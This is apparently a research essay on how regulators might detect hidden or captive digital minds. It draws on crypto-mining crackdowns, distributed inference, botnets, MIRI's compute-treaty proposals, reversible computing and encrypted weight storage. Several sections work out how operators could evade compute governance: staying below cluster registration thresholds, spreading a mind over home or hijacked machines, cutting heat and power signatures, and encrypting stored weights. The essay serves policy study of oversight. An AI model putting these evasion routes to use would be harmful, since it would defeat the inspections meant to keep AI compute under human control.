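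*Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, a news item on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC and a weaker source, puts the total at 427,000 active machines, more than 95% of them unlicensed, drawing over 1,400 megawatts. The 22,000 machines that inspectors seized would be about 5% of the unlicensed ones on this estimate, and less than 4% on Tavanir's estimate of 2,000 megawatts.

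Philpot's figures suggest that inspectors did much better. He estimates that Iranian miners made about 9 exahashes a second before American and Israeli strikes disrupted the grid in February 2026. That would take about 90,000 machines making 100 trillion guesses a second each, and inspectors would have seized about a quarter of them. Tavanir may exaggerate the amount of mining, since its managers blame miners for the power cuts, while industry analysts may miss miners who disguise their location. If inspectors find a quarter of the machines each year, a hidden machine runs for about four years on average before they find it, but if they find only 4%, most machines will wear out first.

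In December 2026, with Iran short of electricity, its parliament went further and amended the law to ban mining without official permission, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

### Why hidden minds could be harder to find

The Malaysian campaign relies on miners stealing electricity, but someone running hidden digital minds would have little reason to steal it. The Johor miners made an estimated 80,000 to 100,000 ringgit a month, and their electricity would have cost about 67,500. An H100 costs 30,000 dollars or more but uses only about 900 dollars of electricity a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, so anyone who could afford the chip could afford to run it. If the operator pays the bill, the transformer's reading matches the customers' meters, and the method that works best against miners would not detect the operator.

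Heat, noise and steady demand would remain as clues. Tavanir says one mining machine uses as much electricity as ten households, so a house like those in Johor would use as much as about 180 homes. A power company could see that in its own billing records, whether or not the customer paid. High demand is a much weaker clue in a shop or workshop, where a load of 50 kilowatts is ordinary.

Miners also have to send their results over the network to get paid, and members of mining pools send partial results all day. Investigators can look for this traffic, but a computer running a captive digital mind need not send anything out.

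Publication also gives investigators a total. Bitcoin's network sets a difficulty, D, which fixes how many guesses are needed on average to add the next batch of transactions to its records. Anyone can read D and time how often new batches appear, so anyone can estimate how many guesses the whole world makes per second:

H = D × 2^32 / T

T is the average time between batches in seconds, and the network keeps it close to 600 by adjusting D. With D at 131 trillion, miners worldwide compute about 940 exahashes a second, which is Philpot's figure for mid-2026. Cambridge's researchers could therefore get the total amount of mining right even if they were wrong about where the machines were. When China's share fell to zero, the total fell too and then recovered, so the researchers could ask where the recovered computing power was. Running digital minds does not produce a public total like this.

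A mining machine is also easy to identify, because its chips are built to make one kind of guess and are useless for almost anything else. Police who find a room full of them know what they were for, but if they found AI servers instead, they would still have to find out what the servers had been computing.

A small host could also avoid hiring staff, who might reveal the operation. The Johor mine employed a manager for the four buildings and two technicians, each on about 5,000 ringgit a month, and its landlords could have talked too.

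Hidden minds might be easier to track than miners have been, though. A government that registers mining machines has to rely on their owners to report them, while inspectors could count advanced AI chips at the few factories that make them. And a neighbour who would ignore a miner might report someone suspected of holding a digital person captive.

The three crackdowns also pitted a state against private miners. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining on 7 May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that mining there grew by about 20% over the quarter. According to Luxor's study of the country, most of it comes from the state, which restricts private miners on the residential grid while using surplus power at the source. If a government hid minds in the same way, foreign inspectors could not rely on the meter data, police raids or rewards that exposed miners elsewhere.

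## Minds spread over many small or hijacked devices

Each building in the Johor raids drew about 50 kilowatts, and finding them still took a month. A hidden mind could use far less power in any one place if it fits on one private computer or is split across many. Inspectors might notice the network connecting a split mind's computers, but a mind on one computer needs only electricity from outside.

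### One mind on one computer

No private computer has nearly enough memory to hold an emulated brain. At Hanson's figure of 125 terabytes, the brain would fill the memory of about 5,200 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. At the roadmap's figure of 8,000 terabytes, it would fill about 330,000.

AI models need much less. DeepSeek's V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or about 340 at half a byte, with some loss of quality. In March 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory for about 10,000 dollars. It can read about 800 gigabytes a second from memory, and the half-byte version of V3 uses about 18.5 gigabytes of parameters for each token, so the computer could produce at most about 43 tokens a second. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second.

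If a system like V3 counts as a mind, one person could run it in a bedroom on a few hundred watts. The chip accounts would not show it because they leave out consumer hardware, and the machine would give off less heat than a hairdryer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better hardware and new training methods to move more AI work onto such machines.

### Splitting a mind across machines

A mind that is too big for one computer has to run on several, and the number depends on how much memory each one has. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes Petals, a program that lets volunteers run a language model together, and tests it on BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. A gaming card from 2020 calculates fast enough to produce a BLOOM token in under a second, but it can hold only a small part of the model. Without compression, the whole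 model takes up the memory of 44 such cards.

A mind split across several machines has to pass data between them. In Petals, each machine runs some consecutive layers of the model and sends the result to the next machine. For a model the size of GPT-3, the result for one token is about 24 kilobytes. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), so uploading each result takes about 3 milliseconds.

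An emulated brain would have to send far more data. If each neuron fires once per second and each spike takes four bytes, the neurons produce 400 gigabytes for every second of the mind's time, or 77 megabytes per card when divided among 5,200 gaming cards. But a neuron connects to thousands of others, many of which would be on other machines. If each spike had to reach 100 machines, every card would have to upload 7.7 gigabytes for each second of the mind's time, which takes about 17 minutes on a home connection. At that rate, the mind would experience less than nine hours in a calendar year.

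Distance adds a delay to each exchange, however little data it carries. Petals ran a 70-billion-parameter model on three machines at 2.29 tokens a second when a signal's round trip took under 5 milliseconds, and at 1.57 when it took 100. The longer delay added 0.2 seconds to each token, which equals four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds. The data goes from the user to the first machine, then to the second, then to the third, and back to the user.

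Home computers also drop out when their owners switch them off. In a test on a smaller model where one transfer in a hundred failed, a program that restarted after each failure slowed from 17.1 to 0.18 tokens a second, while Petals, which kept copies of recent data, ran at 3.38. Saving copies would be much more work for an emulated brain, because its whole state keeps changing.

### From delay to running speed

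The effect of delay on a mind's speed is easy to calculate:

real time per second of the mind's time = c + n × d

Here c is how long the machines take to compute one second of the mind's time, n is the number of exchanges that must happen one after another in that second, and d is the delay of each. The table gives n × d, the time spent waiting for the network.

| Mind | Exchanges per second of its time | Same data centre (0.01 ms) | Same city (5 ms) | Across a continent (50 ms) |
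|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 on 28 gaming cards, at talking speed | 92 | 0.001 s | 0.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Emulated brain, parts exchange spikes every 10 ms | 100 | 0.001 s | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Emulated brain, parts exchange spikes every 1 ms | 1,000 | 0.01 s | 5 s | 50 s |

The brain appears twice because neighbouring neurons affect each other within about a millisecond, while signals between distant regions can take 10 milliseconds or more. So how often the parts must exchange spikes depends on where engineers divide the brain.

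Suppose the machines could compute the brain in the last row at human speed, so that c is one second. Spreading them across a continent would add a 50-second delay, so the brain would take 51 seconds to live one second. If the machines were so weak that c was 1,000 seconds, the same delay would raise the total to 1,050 seconds, an increase of only 5%. Distance therefore slows a mind proportionally much less if it already runs slowly. A slower mind also needs less bandwidth, because it has longer to send the same data.

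An operator willing to run a model slowly may not need a network. One computer can keep a large model in its ordinary memory and load it into the graphics card piece by piece. The Petals team calculated that this could run BLOOM at 0.18 tokens a second at most, about 18 times slower than talking, compared with 0.83 for 14 machines connected over the internet. Operators may also run models slowly to save energy, which raises separate problems for inspectors.

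AI models can also avoid some of the delay by producing more text on each trip through the machines. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a model that refines a whole passage on each trip instead of adding one token. They work for the company developing it and have tested its text quality only on small models. This method would not work for an emulated brain, because each moment of its activity depends on the one before.

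### What volunteers have achieved

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project to date. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, hundreds of thousands of people lent it their computers. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* reported 4,630,510 processor cores and 435,563 graphics cards in March 2020. Epoch AI puts the network's peak at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, which was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

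That is only about 2,400 H100-equivalents, or the capacity of a 2.4-megawatt site today. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because Folding@home needs more precise arithmetic than AI does, and an H100 is about 15 times slower at it. But even at that higher precision, the network would have matched at most about 36,000 H100s, far fewer than the largest AI data centres have.

Folding@home also had an easier task than running a mind. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* explains that the project's researchers found ways to divide a long simulation into small ones that run completely independently. A volunteer's computer could work alone for hours before sending back its result. Separate minds can run independently in this way but the parts of one mind cannot, so a network like Folding@home would be poorly suited to running one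 emulated brain and well suited to running many small AI minds, one on each computer.

### Hijacked computers

Criminals have assembled networks of similar size without the owners' permission. Mirai, which spread in 2016 and was used to flood websites with traffic, controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak, mostly cameras and home routers. Such devices are nearly useless for running minds. If each had 64 megabytes to spare, it would take more than 10,000 of them to hold V3, and if passing data from one device to the next took 50 milliseconds, each token would take almost nine minutes.

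Networks of hijacked PCs and servers are a closer comparison. Smominru used more than 526,000 Windows machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint and its partners measured the network by taking over internet addresses that infected machines contacted and counting the machines that connected. They could also see how much it mined, because the coins went to a known account. In 2019 the French police took over the server that controlled Retadup, another mining network, and used it to make about 850,000 computers delete the malware.

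The largest known case, the 911 S5 network, lasted much longer, from 2014 to 2022. It rented out access to victims' internet connections, so that its customers' traffic seemed to come from ordinary homes. American officials announced in May 2024 that it had been dismantled and linked it to more than 19 million internet addresses, though one computer can use several addresses over the years. Their investigation began with purchases made with stolen credit cards.

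In most of these cases the network harmed or paid someone outside it, which gave investigators a place to start. A network that ran captive minds would not have to attack websites, collect coins or commit fraud. It would still have to infect computers and stay in contact with them, and security companies look for both. Some owners might also notice the fan noise or a higher electricity bill, since a gaming card running at 350 watts around the clock uses about 250 kilowatt-hours a month. But the known cases are only those that somebody discovered, so they cannot show how many similar networks escaped notice.

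### AI over ordinary internet links

People have also begun to train and run AI models openly over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies linking several of their own data centres and communities pooling computers over ordinary connections. Only the second resembles a network of small hidden devices.

Training is the harder task. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like V3 would take about 5,000 years if home computers with 60-megabit uploads shared every update. Newer methods reduce the data sent by letting each computer train its own copy for many steps before the copies are combined, and by compressing what the computers send. In December 2025 the largest community-trained models had still used only about a thousandth as much computing as leading ones. Epoch AI found that the computing used by community projects was growing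 about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but thought the projects were unlikely to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model that volunteers trained over the internet, used about a seventh as much computing as V3.

Running a trained model across distant machines is already practical at modest sizes. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a 30-billion-parameter model on three machines in different American states. Sending one step's data between machines took 57.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.1 in a data centre, and accounted for more than half of the running time. With better software, a model of the same size ran on single graphics cards in California, New Jersey and Canada at 108 tokens a second across 32 conversations, or 3.4 tokens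 a second each, which is about the speed of speech. *Parallax* (2025) reports that volunteers' graphics cards can serve language models well if the software assigns work according to measured delays.

Inspectors monitoring network traffic would see little sign of a mind spread over many devices. An AI mind that talks at normal speed sends about 0.6 megabits a second between machines, less than a typical video call, and most internet traffic is encrypted.

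### Would MIRI's safeguards catch a few minds?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could evade an AI treaty by training a large model on many small groups of chips. Rahman works at MIRI, which has proposed a treaty requiring registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. He simulated about two years of training on groups below that limit, linked by 100-megabit connections with 100-millisecond delays. The simulator predicted that seven groups costing $6.3 million could match the computing used to train V3. Matching the computing used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was more than ten times V3's, would take 625 groups and $441 million, and the resulting model would be only as good as one trained centrally with a third of the computing. These predictions extrapolate from experiments with at most 16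 copies of much smaller models.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that such an operation would still be very unlikely to stay secret. The treaty's members would first bring nearly all existing AI chips under supervision, so few would be left to hide. Technicians would have to install and repair equipment at tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the operation for a reward. Inspecting one site might also turn up evidence leading to the others. The estimate of tens of thousands of sites looks too high, since Rahman's largest example needs about 4,700. But even a few hundred sites would need many staff, and the argument seems sound for training a large model.

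The registration rule is much weaker against running a few AI minds, because it covers only clusters larger than 16 H100s, and 16 H100s can hold 85 conversations with V3. Rahman would add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which is exactly what 16 H100s have. He chose that figure to keep research workstations and ordinary AI servers exempt. The limit would make illicit training more expensive, but 85 minds would just fit within it.

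As with small hidden sites, staff and money are poor clues. A person with one computer has no accomplices who might talk, and nobody would investigate a $10,000 purchase. If several linked computers run one mind, inspectors who find one could look for the others, but finding a computer that runs a whole mind by itself would not lead them to any more.

An emulated brain, by contrast, would be far above the treaty's threshold even on Hanson's figure. If the operator spread one across thousands of machines in private homes, it would run very slowly, and other people could examine the machines. Most of MIRI's argument still holds in that case, though a chip register would have to include gaming cards.

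Training spread over many devices must also combine the results into one model, while a thousand small AI minds can stay separate. Inspectors who found one would learn nothing about the other 999 unless the same person ran them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the sceptic Milton Mueller, who argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it in general would require total control of that infrastructure. He considers such control unrealistic at best. His claim is too strong for large data centres, but it describes the search for one small mind quite well.

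### Checking private computers

Suppose a country has 10 million private computers that could each run a mind. As with racks, a 95% chance of finding a single captive mind would require examining 95% of them, or 9.5 million. A false alarm rate of 1% would then lead to closer searches of about 95,000 innocent households. If each inspector made 1,000 visits a year, one round would take 9,500 inspectors a full year, and the captive could move to another computer before it ended.

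Inspectors visiting in person would need to see what programs the computer was running and what its memory and drives held, not just its serial number. Most people's computers hold letters, photographs, medical records and bank details. Software could do the checking remotely, but it would need the same access all the time, and the owner could disconnect the computer.

Similar checks have met public opposition and legal limits. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers and privacy groups objected that governments could make Apple search for other things, and the company dropped the plan in 2022. Apple had a list of images to look for, but an unlicensed mind might match no known file. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2008 that the state may secretly search a person's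 computer only if there is evidence of a concrete danger to something of overriding importance, such as a life, and normally only with a judge's approval. Danger to a captive mind might meet that test if the law counted the mind as a person, but officials would need evidence of the danger before searching.

A digital inspector that forgets everything except its verdict, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, would reduce the intrusion. But it would still need full access to every computer, and somebody would have to make sure it looked only for minds.

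A government could instead record sales of private computers with enough memory to run a mind, as pharmacies in some countries record sales of cold medicines that people can turn into illegal drugs. A threshold of 300 gigabytes would affect few households and still cover any computer able to hold all of V3 in memory. But a 30-billion-parameter model takes only about 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. If a model of that size ever counted as a mind, the government would have to record sales of every good gaming computer.

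## Slow, cold and reversible computing

Inspectors searching for a hidden computer from outside mostly look for the electricity it uses and the heat it gives off. These signs are already getting weaker because ordinary chips use less energy per operation every year. Physics sets a minimum for the heat from ordinary computing. Today's machines are far above this minimum, and some computers could in principle go below it.

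### The least heat that erasing a bit can give off

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it throws information away. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the cell has lost entropy, a measure of disorder. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost. They gain it as heat:

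Q ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit.

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and a computer can move or copy a bit without erasing any. Before Landauer, people often assumed that every step of a computation had to release at least this much heat. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) quotes a 1949 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann said so.

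Experiments support both halves of this claim. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored one bit in the position of a microscopic bead that could rest in either of two places. When they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat fell and levelled off at Landauer's limit. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) describes a similar test on tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews an experiment in which moving electric charge through a resistor without erasing information produced far less heat than the limit.

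### How far today's machines are from the limit

An H100 uses about 10^-12 joules per operation, including its share of the building's cooling. According to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026), the Dutch company Euclyd claims a similar figure for the arithmetic on its first chip, 4.1 × 10^-12 joules for a multiplication and an addition together.

Bennett estimated that a typical computer erases about one bit per logic step, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers takes very roughly a thousand such steps. A mind that needs 10^15 such operations a second would then erase 10^18 bits a second. At Landauer's limit, that would release about 3 milliwatts of heat. Today's chips release about 1 kilowatt for the same work, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

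| Machine | One mind at 10^15 operations a second | 10,000 minds |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, by speed alone | 1 kW | 10 MW |
| Hardware as efficient as a brain | 20 W | 200 kW |
| Landauer's limit, 1,000 bits erased per operation | 3 mW | 30 W |

At the limit, a population large enough to threaten wages in the earlier example would give off less heat than a laptop. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. But brains show that hardware can be far more energy-efficient than an H100, and a 200-kilowatt data centre is already much too small to identify from satellite images.

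### Computing without erasing

Most logic gates erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that physics sets no minimum for the heat from such gates.

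A reversible computer accumulates scratch work, and erasing it to free memory would release the heat that reversible computing is meant to avoid. Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) showed how to clear the scratch work without erasing anything. The computer runs the program forwards, recording every step, and copies the answer onto blank memory. It then runs the program backwards, which undoes the recorded steps until the scratch memory is blank and only the input and the copied answer remain.

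A reversible computer can record the bits it would otherwise erase, then run backward to clear the record, which takes about twice as many steps. If a mind has 10^15 bits of memory and would normally erase 10^18 bits a second, the record of one second would take up 125,000 terabytes, a thousand times the mind's own memory. Bennett found that a computer can save space by splitting the work into segments, clearing the record after each, and later reversing the whole sequence. With about 32 segments, the mind would need roughly 7,900 terabytes of extra storage, but the computer would perform every step four times.

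After each second, the computer holds the mind's old state as well as its new one. It cannot easily undo the old state, so it must either keep it or erase it. Erasing 10^15 bits once a second would release about 3 microwatts, a thousandth of the earlier figure. Saving 3 milliwatts would hardly justify thousands of terabytes of storage, so designers would more likely reverse the intermediate steps of each multiplication immediately, which needs little extra memory. If that left 32 bits to erase per operation instead of 1,000, the limit would drop to about 0.1 milliwatts.

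### Why slow circuits waste less

In practice, chips lose far more energy by switching than by erasing bits. To turn a 0 into a 1, an ordinary chip connects a wire to the full supply voltage at once, and the resulting current heats the switch. In adiabatic circuits, the supply voltage rises gradually, so the voltage across the switch stays small, and most of the energy stored in the wire can later flow back to the supply.

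*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) gives the loss as

E = (2RC / T) × ½CV²

R is the resistance of the switch, C is the capacitance of the wire (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage, and T here is the time the voltage takes to rise. The second factor is the energy an ordinary circuit loses. If the voltage takes 200 times RC to rise, the adiabatic circuit loses 1% as much energy.

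Doubling the ramp time halves the energy lost per operation. It also halves the number of operations per second, so the circuit's power drops to a quarter. A circuit running a hundred times slower would give off heat at a ten-thousandth of the rate.

The circuit gets this benefit only for information it does not erase. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such chips, notes that erasing a bit in a real circuit uses the full switching energy, many thousands of times Landauer's minimum. Avoiding erasure takes extra wires and steps, which also lose energy, so the tool calculates whether the change is worthwhile for each circuit.

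### What engineers have built

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. The best-known recent one, Ice River from the London company Vaire, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the company's own energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. If the factor is a regular chip's energy use divided by Ice River's, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which is consistent with the Science News figure.

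These are early results on simple circuits. Vaire's technology chief told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the energy-recycling part and kept the logic to adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a line). Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that the technology could halve the electricity for many computations, but nobody had independently verified the claim at the time. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of a 4,000-fold gain and a plan for a competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described the component as promising but in need of further demonstrations.

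A 30% saving would cut a 10-megawatt site to 7 megawatts, which makes little difference to an inspector, but a 4,000-fold saving would cut the same site to 2.5 kilowatts.

Superconductors, which carry current without resistance when very cold, have come much closer to Landauer's limit in the laboratory. The reference list of *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) includes a 2019 paper on an eight-bit adder that lost 24 kT per junction, about 35 times the limit of kT ln 2. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, 2026) stored a bit in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current. Moving the vortex back and forth between two resting places at 4.2 kelvin took as little as four times Landauer's limit per cycle. They did not erase the bit, but calculated that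 erasure would take less than ten times the limit.

Another approach uses the random motion caused by heat to help do the calculation. A team from the company Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claims that this could make some AI work up to 10,000 times more efficient, but IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that the evidence so far comes from simulations.

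### Why cold does not help much

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would release about 71 joules into the room for every joule it removed from the chip, which exactly cancels the reduction. Cooling a computer therefore can't bring the heat of erasure, measured outside the refrigerator, below the room-temperature limit.

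Real refrigerators use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. A small machine that reaches 4 kelvin typically draws several kilowatts to remove a watt or two. Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips shrinks considerably once the refrigerator is included. A hidden superconducting computer would therefore be detectable from its cooling equipment, unless it were large enough to spread that overhead over many minds. A naturally cold place helps only slightly, since Antarctic winter air at −60°C lowers the minimum by less than a third.

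### A slowed mind

An operator could reduce heat without new hardware by running a mind more slowly. On Bostrom and Shulman's view that subjective time is proportional to computing speed, a mind at a hundredth of human speed would take 100 minutes to experience one minute. That minute would feel normal, and the mind could detect the delay only by checking a clock or talking to somebody outside.

Running a mind more slowly on ordinary chips spreads the same heat over a longer time. A mind that needs 1 kilowatt at human speed would average 10 watts at a hundredth of that speed, which is far harder to notice, but it would use as much energy as before for each day it experiences. With ideal adiabatic circuits, the same slowdown would cut the power 10,000-fold but the mind's experience in a calendar year only 100-fold, so the heat that inspectors look for would shrink much more than the harm they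 want to prevent.

Running an emulated brain slowly can also solve an operator's memory problem. At human speed, the program for a brain of Hanson's size must read some 800 terabytes a second. If the brain ran 8,000 times slower, twenty ordinary solid-state drives could in principle supply the data. The drives would use a few hundred watts at most, and the brain would live just over an hour per calendar year. This estimate ignores the time and wear of writing to the drives, so the real speed would be lower. Even so, inspectors who care about minds running this slowly cannot assume that an emulated brain needs a large building.

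But slowing the minds also gives inspectors more time. A thousand minds at a hundredth of human speed would together live ten days per calendar day, so they would take eight years to accumulate one 80-year lifetime. The thousand minds in the earlier example, running at ten times human speed, would take less than three days. Slowed minds are also nearly useless as hidden workers, since one that normally speaks 150 words a minute would manage one and a half.

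Slowing captives down harms them in another way. A captive who experiences one year at a hundredth of human speed will come out a century later, when everyone they knew has probably died. If the law limits the number of minds, a slow mind counts as much as a fast one, and its operator may be able to speed it up later.

### What limits the threat

Transistors leak current even when they are not switching, so the slower a chip runs, the larger the share of its energy that goes to leakage. Suppose an adiabatic chip loses 100 watts to switching and 1 watt to leakage at full speed. It would draw 2 watts running ten times slower and slightly more than 1 watt running a hundred times slower, at which point it would use as much energy per operation as it did at full speed. Slowing the chip further could not reduce its heat below the 1 watt of leakage, about a hundredth of its original power.

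The power supply also limits how much energy a reversible chip can save. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* explains that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the saving comes from recycling it. If the supply loses a tenth of the energy each time it passes through, the chip can save at most 90%, however slow its logic. A supply that recycles energy by resonance, as Ice River's does, is also hard to slow down. A resonant circuit's frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of its inductance, so running the same circuit a hundred times slower takes 10,000 times the inductance, which normally means much bulkier coils. According to *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, one of the main unsolved problems is the lack of fast, cheap switches with much lower adiabatic losses than transistors.

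Errors matter more as a machine gets closer to the limit. Bennett's example is the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, which normally uses about 20 kT per letter and makes less than one mistake in 10,000. With less energy, it would move backwards almost as often as forwards, and mistakes would accumulate while it made little progress. He calculates that a copying system with a built-in error rate of one in 10,000 would make about one error in 1,000 if it used 0.1 kT per step, and would produce almost pure nonsense at 0.0001 kT. Correcting errors means erasing the wrong values, which itself uses energy. Nobody knows how many errors an emulated brain could tolerate. Living brains are noisy, so an emulated one may tolerate more than a bank's computer could, but errors in stored memories would add up over a long life.

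Fast computers that give off no heat are possible in theory. In a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, perfectly elastic balls compute by bouncing off mirrors and each other. But each collision roughly doubles any small error in a ball's path, and Bennett calculated that even the gravity of turbulent gas in nearby stars would scramble the computation within a few hundred collisions.

Memory also gives off heat while the mind is idle. The fast memory in an H100 loses its contents unless the chip refreshes them many times a second, so slowing a mind does little to reduce that heat. Flash drives keep data without power, but they are slow and wear out with repeated writing.

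Finally, somebody would have to manufacture far more hardware, because an adiabatic chip that runs a hundred times slower needs about a hundred times as much circuitry to do the same work in the same time. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that designers could make up for the slowness of cool-running chips by packing them more closely, but that this would cost more. If the hardware cost as much as an H100's, running a mind at human speed would take $3 million of circuitry and save about $900 of electricity a year. Only somebody trying to hide would pay that, unless the technology first became common for other reasons.

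### Which checks still work

Thermal images, counts of cooling units, electricity records and underwater microphones are all less useful for detecting a computer that uses less power. Power meters at declared data centres also become less reliable, because an operator who secretly installed reversible chips could do far more computing than inspectors would estimate from the meters. Inspectors could correct for this only if they knew which chips were in the racks.

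Chip registers, memory tests, traffic records and informers don't depend on detecting heat. A slowed mind takes up as much memory as a fast one, so a test that fills a declared machine's memory would work equally well on both. Traffic records would be less useful, since a slow mind sends and receives very little.

The register's main strength is that only a few factories can make leading AI chips. But Vaire had Ice River made with a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations older than the H100's and available at many more factories. Inspectors would have to add reversible processors to the register before they became common. They would also have to track large amounts of memory, because a mind that runs slowly enough needs hardly any processors.

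## Stored copies that give no sign of themselves

Heat, electricity use, memory tests and traffic records can reveal a mind only while it is running. A copy stored on a drive or memory card draws no power when nobody is reading it, and a duplicate works as well as the original. A licensing body trying to learn how many minds somebody could start tomorrow would have to find these files or make sure that nobody could start them.

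### How little space a stored mind takes up

A microSD card is about the size of a fingernail, weighs about a quarter of a gram and can hold 2 terabytes. A data-centre drive that holds about 122 terabytes is slightly bigger than a pack of playing cards. The table applies these figures to the file sizes given earlier and compares the results with the hardware needed to run each mind at full speed.

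| Stored mind | File size | 2 TB cards | 122 TB drives | H100s to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 | 0.67 TB | 1, with room for a second copy | 1, with room for about 180 more copies | 9 |
| Roadmap, groups of neurons | 50 TB | 25 | 1 | about 600 |
| Hanson | 125 TB | 63 | 2 | about 1,600 |
| Roadmap, single neurons with spikes | 8,000 TB | 4,000 | 66 | about 100,000 |
| Roadmap, currents inside neurons | 10,000 TB | 5,000 | 82 | about 10 million |

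Four thousand cards would fill about two-thirds of a litre and weigh about a kilogram. Running the mind stored on them would take roughly 100 megawatts. Brain scans would be much bulkier. At the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' range, they would fill about 820,000 of the large drives, but nobody needs to keep them once the emulation works.

Storage also costs too little to stand out in financial records. Commercial archives charge about a dollar a month per terabyte, so storing V3 would cost about 8 dollars a year and Hanson's brain about 1,500. The blog post *Model weight preservation* puts the cost for one of Anthropic's models at less than 100 dollars a year, but this is weak evidence because the author got the figure by asking three chatbots. Inspectors also can't wait for the files to decay, because archive tapes keep data for decades.

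### Why searching for known files fails

If inspectors could read a drive, they could find exact copies of licensed minds by computing a short code from each file, as the traffic recorders in data centres do, and comparing it with a list of codes for those minds. Rounding a model's parameters slightly differently would change the code, but inspectors could still recognise the model by comparing the parameters themselves.

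Encryption defeats both methods. It scrambles a file with a secret key, and the result looks like random data to anyone without the key. Two copies of the same mind encrypted with different keys have no visible similarity. Keys are typically at least 128 bits long, and trying every 128-bit key would take about 500 trillion years even if each of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents tested a billion keys a second. Random-looking data isn't suspicious in itself, since most modern phones and many laptops encrypt their contents by default.

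Investigators sometimes get past encryption, usually because someone chose a weak password or left a machine unlocked. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) describes files that Swiss investigators seized in 2004 from three members of the Tinner family, who were associated with the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. The files held more than 1,000 megabytes and were hard to decipher, but the investigators found nuclear weapon designs in them. However, the investigators already had suspects and files, and inspectors looking for hidden minds would often have neither.

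A state can also order people to hand over their encryption keys. British law allows up to two years in prison for refusing, or five in cases that involve national security or child indecency. Someone who faced 20 years for holding a captive mind would rather serve two, so the penalty for refusing would have to come close to the penalty for the crime.

### Proving that one device is empty

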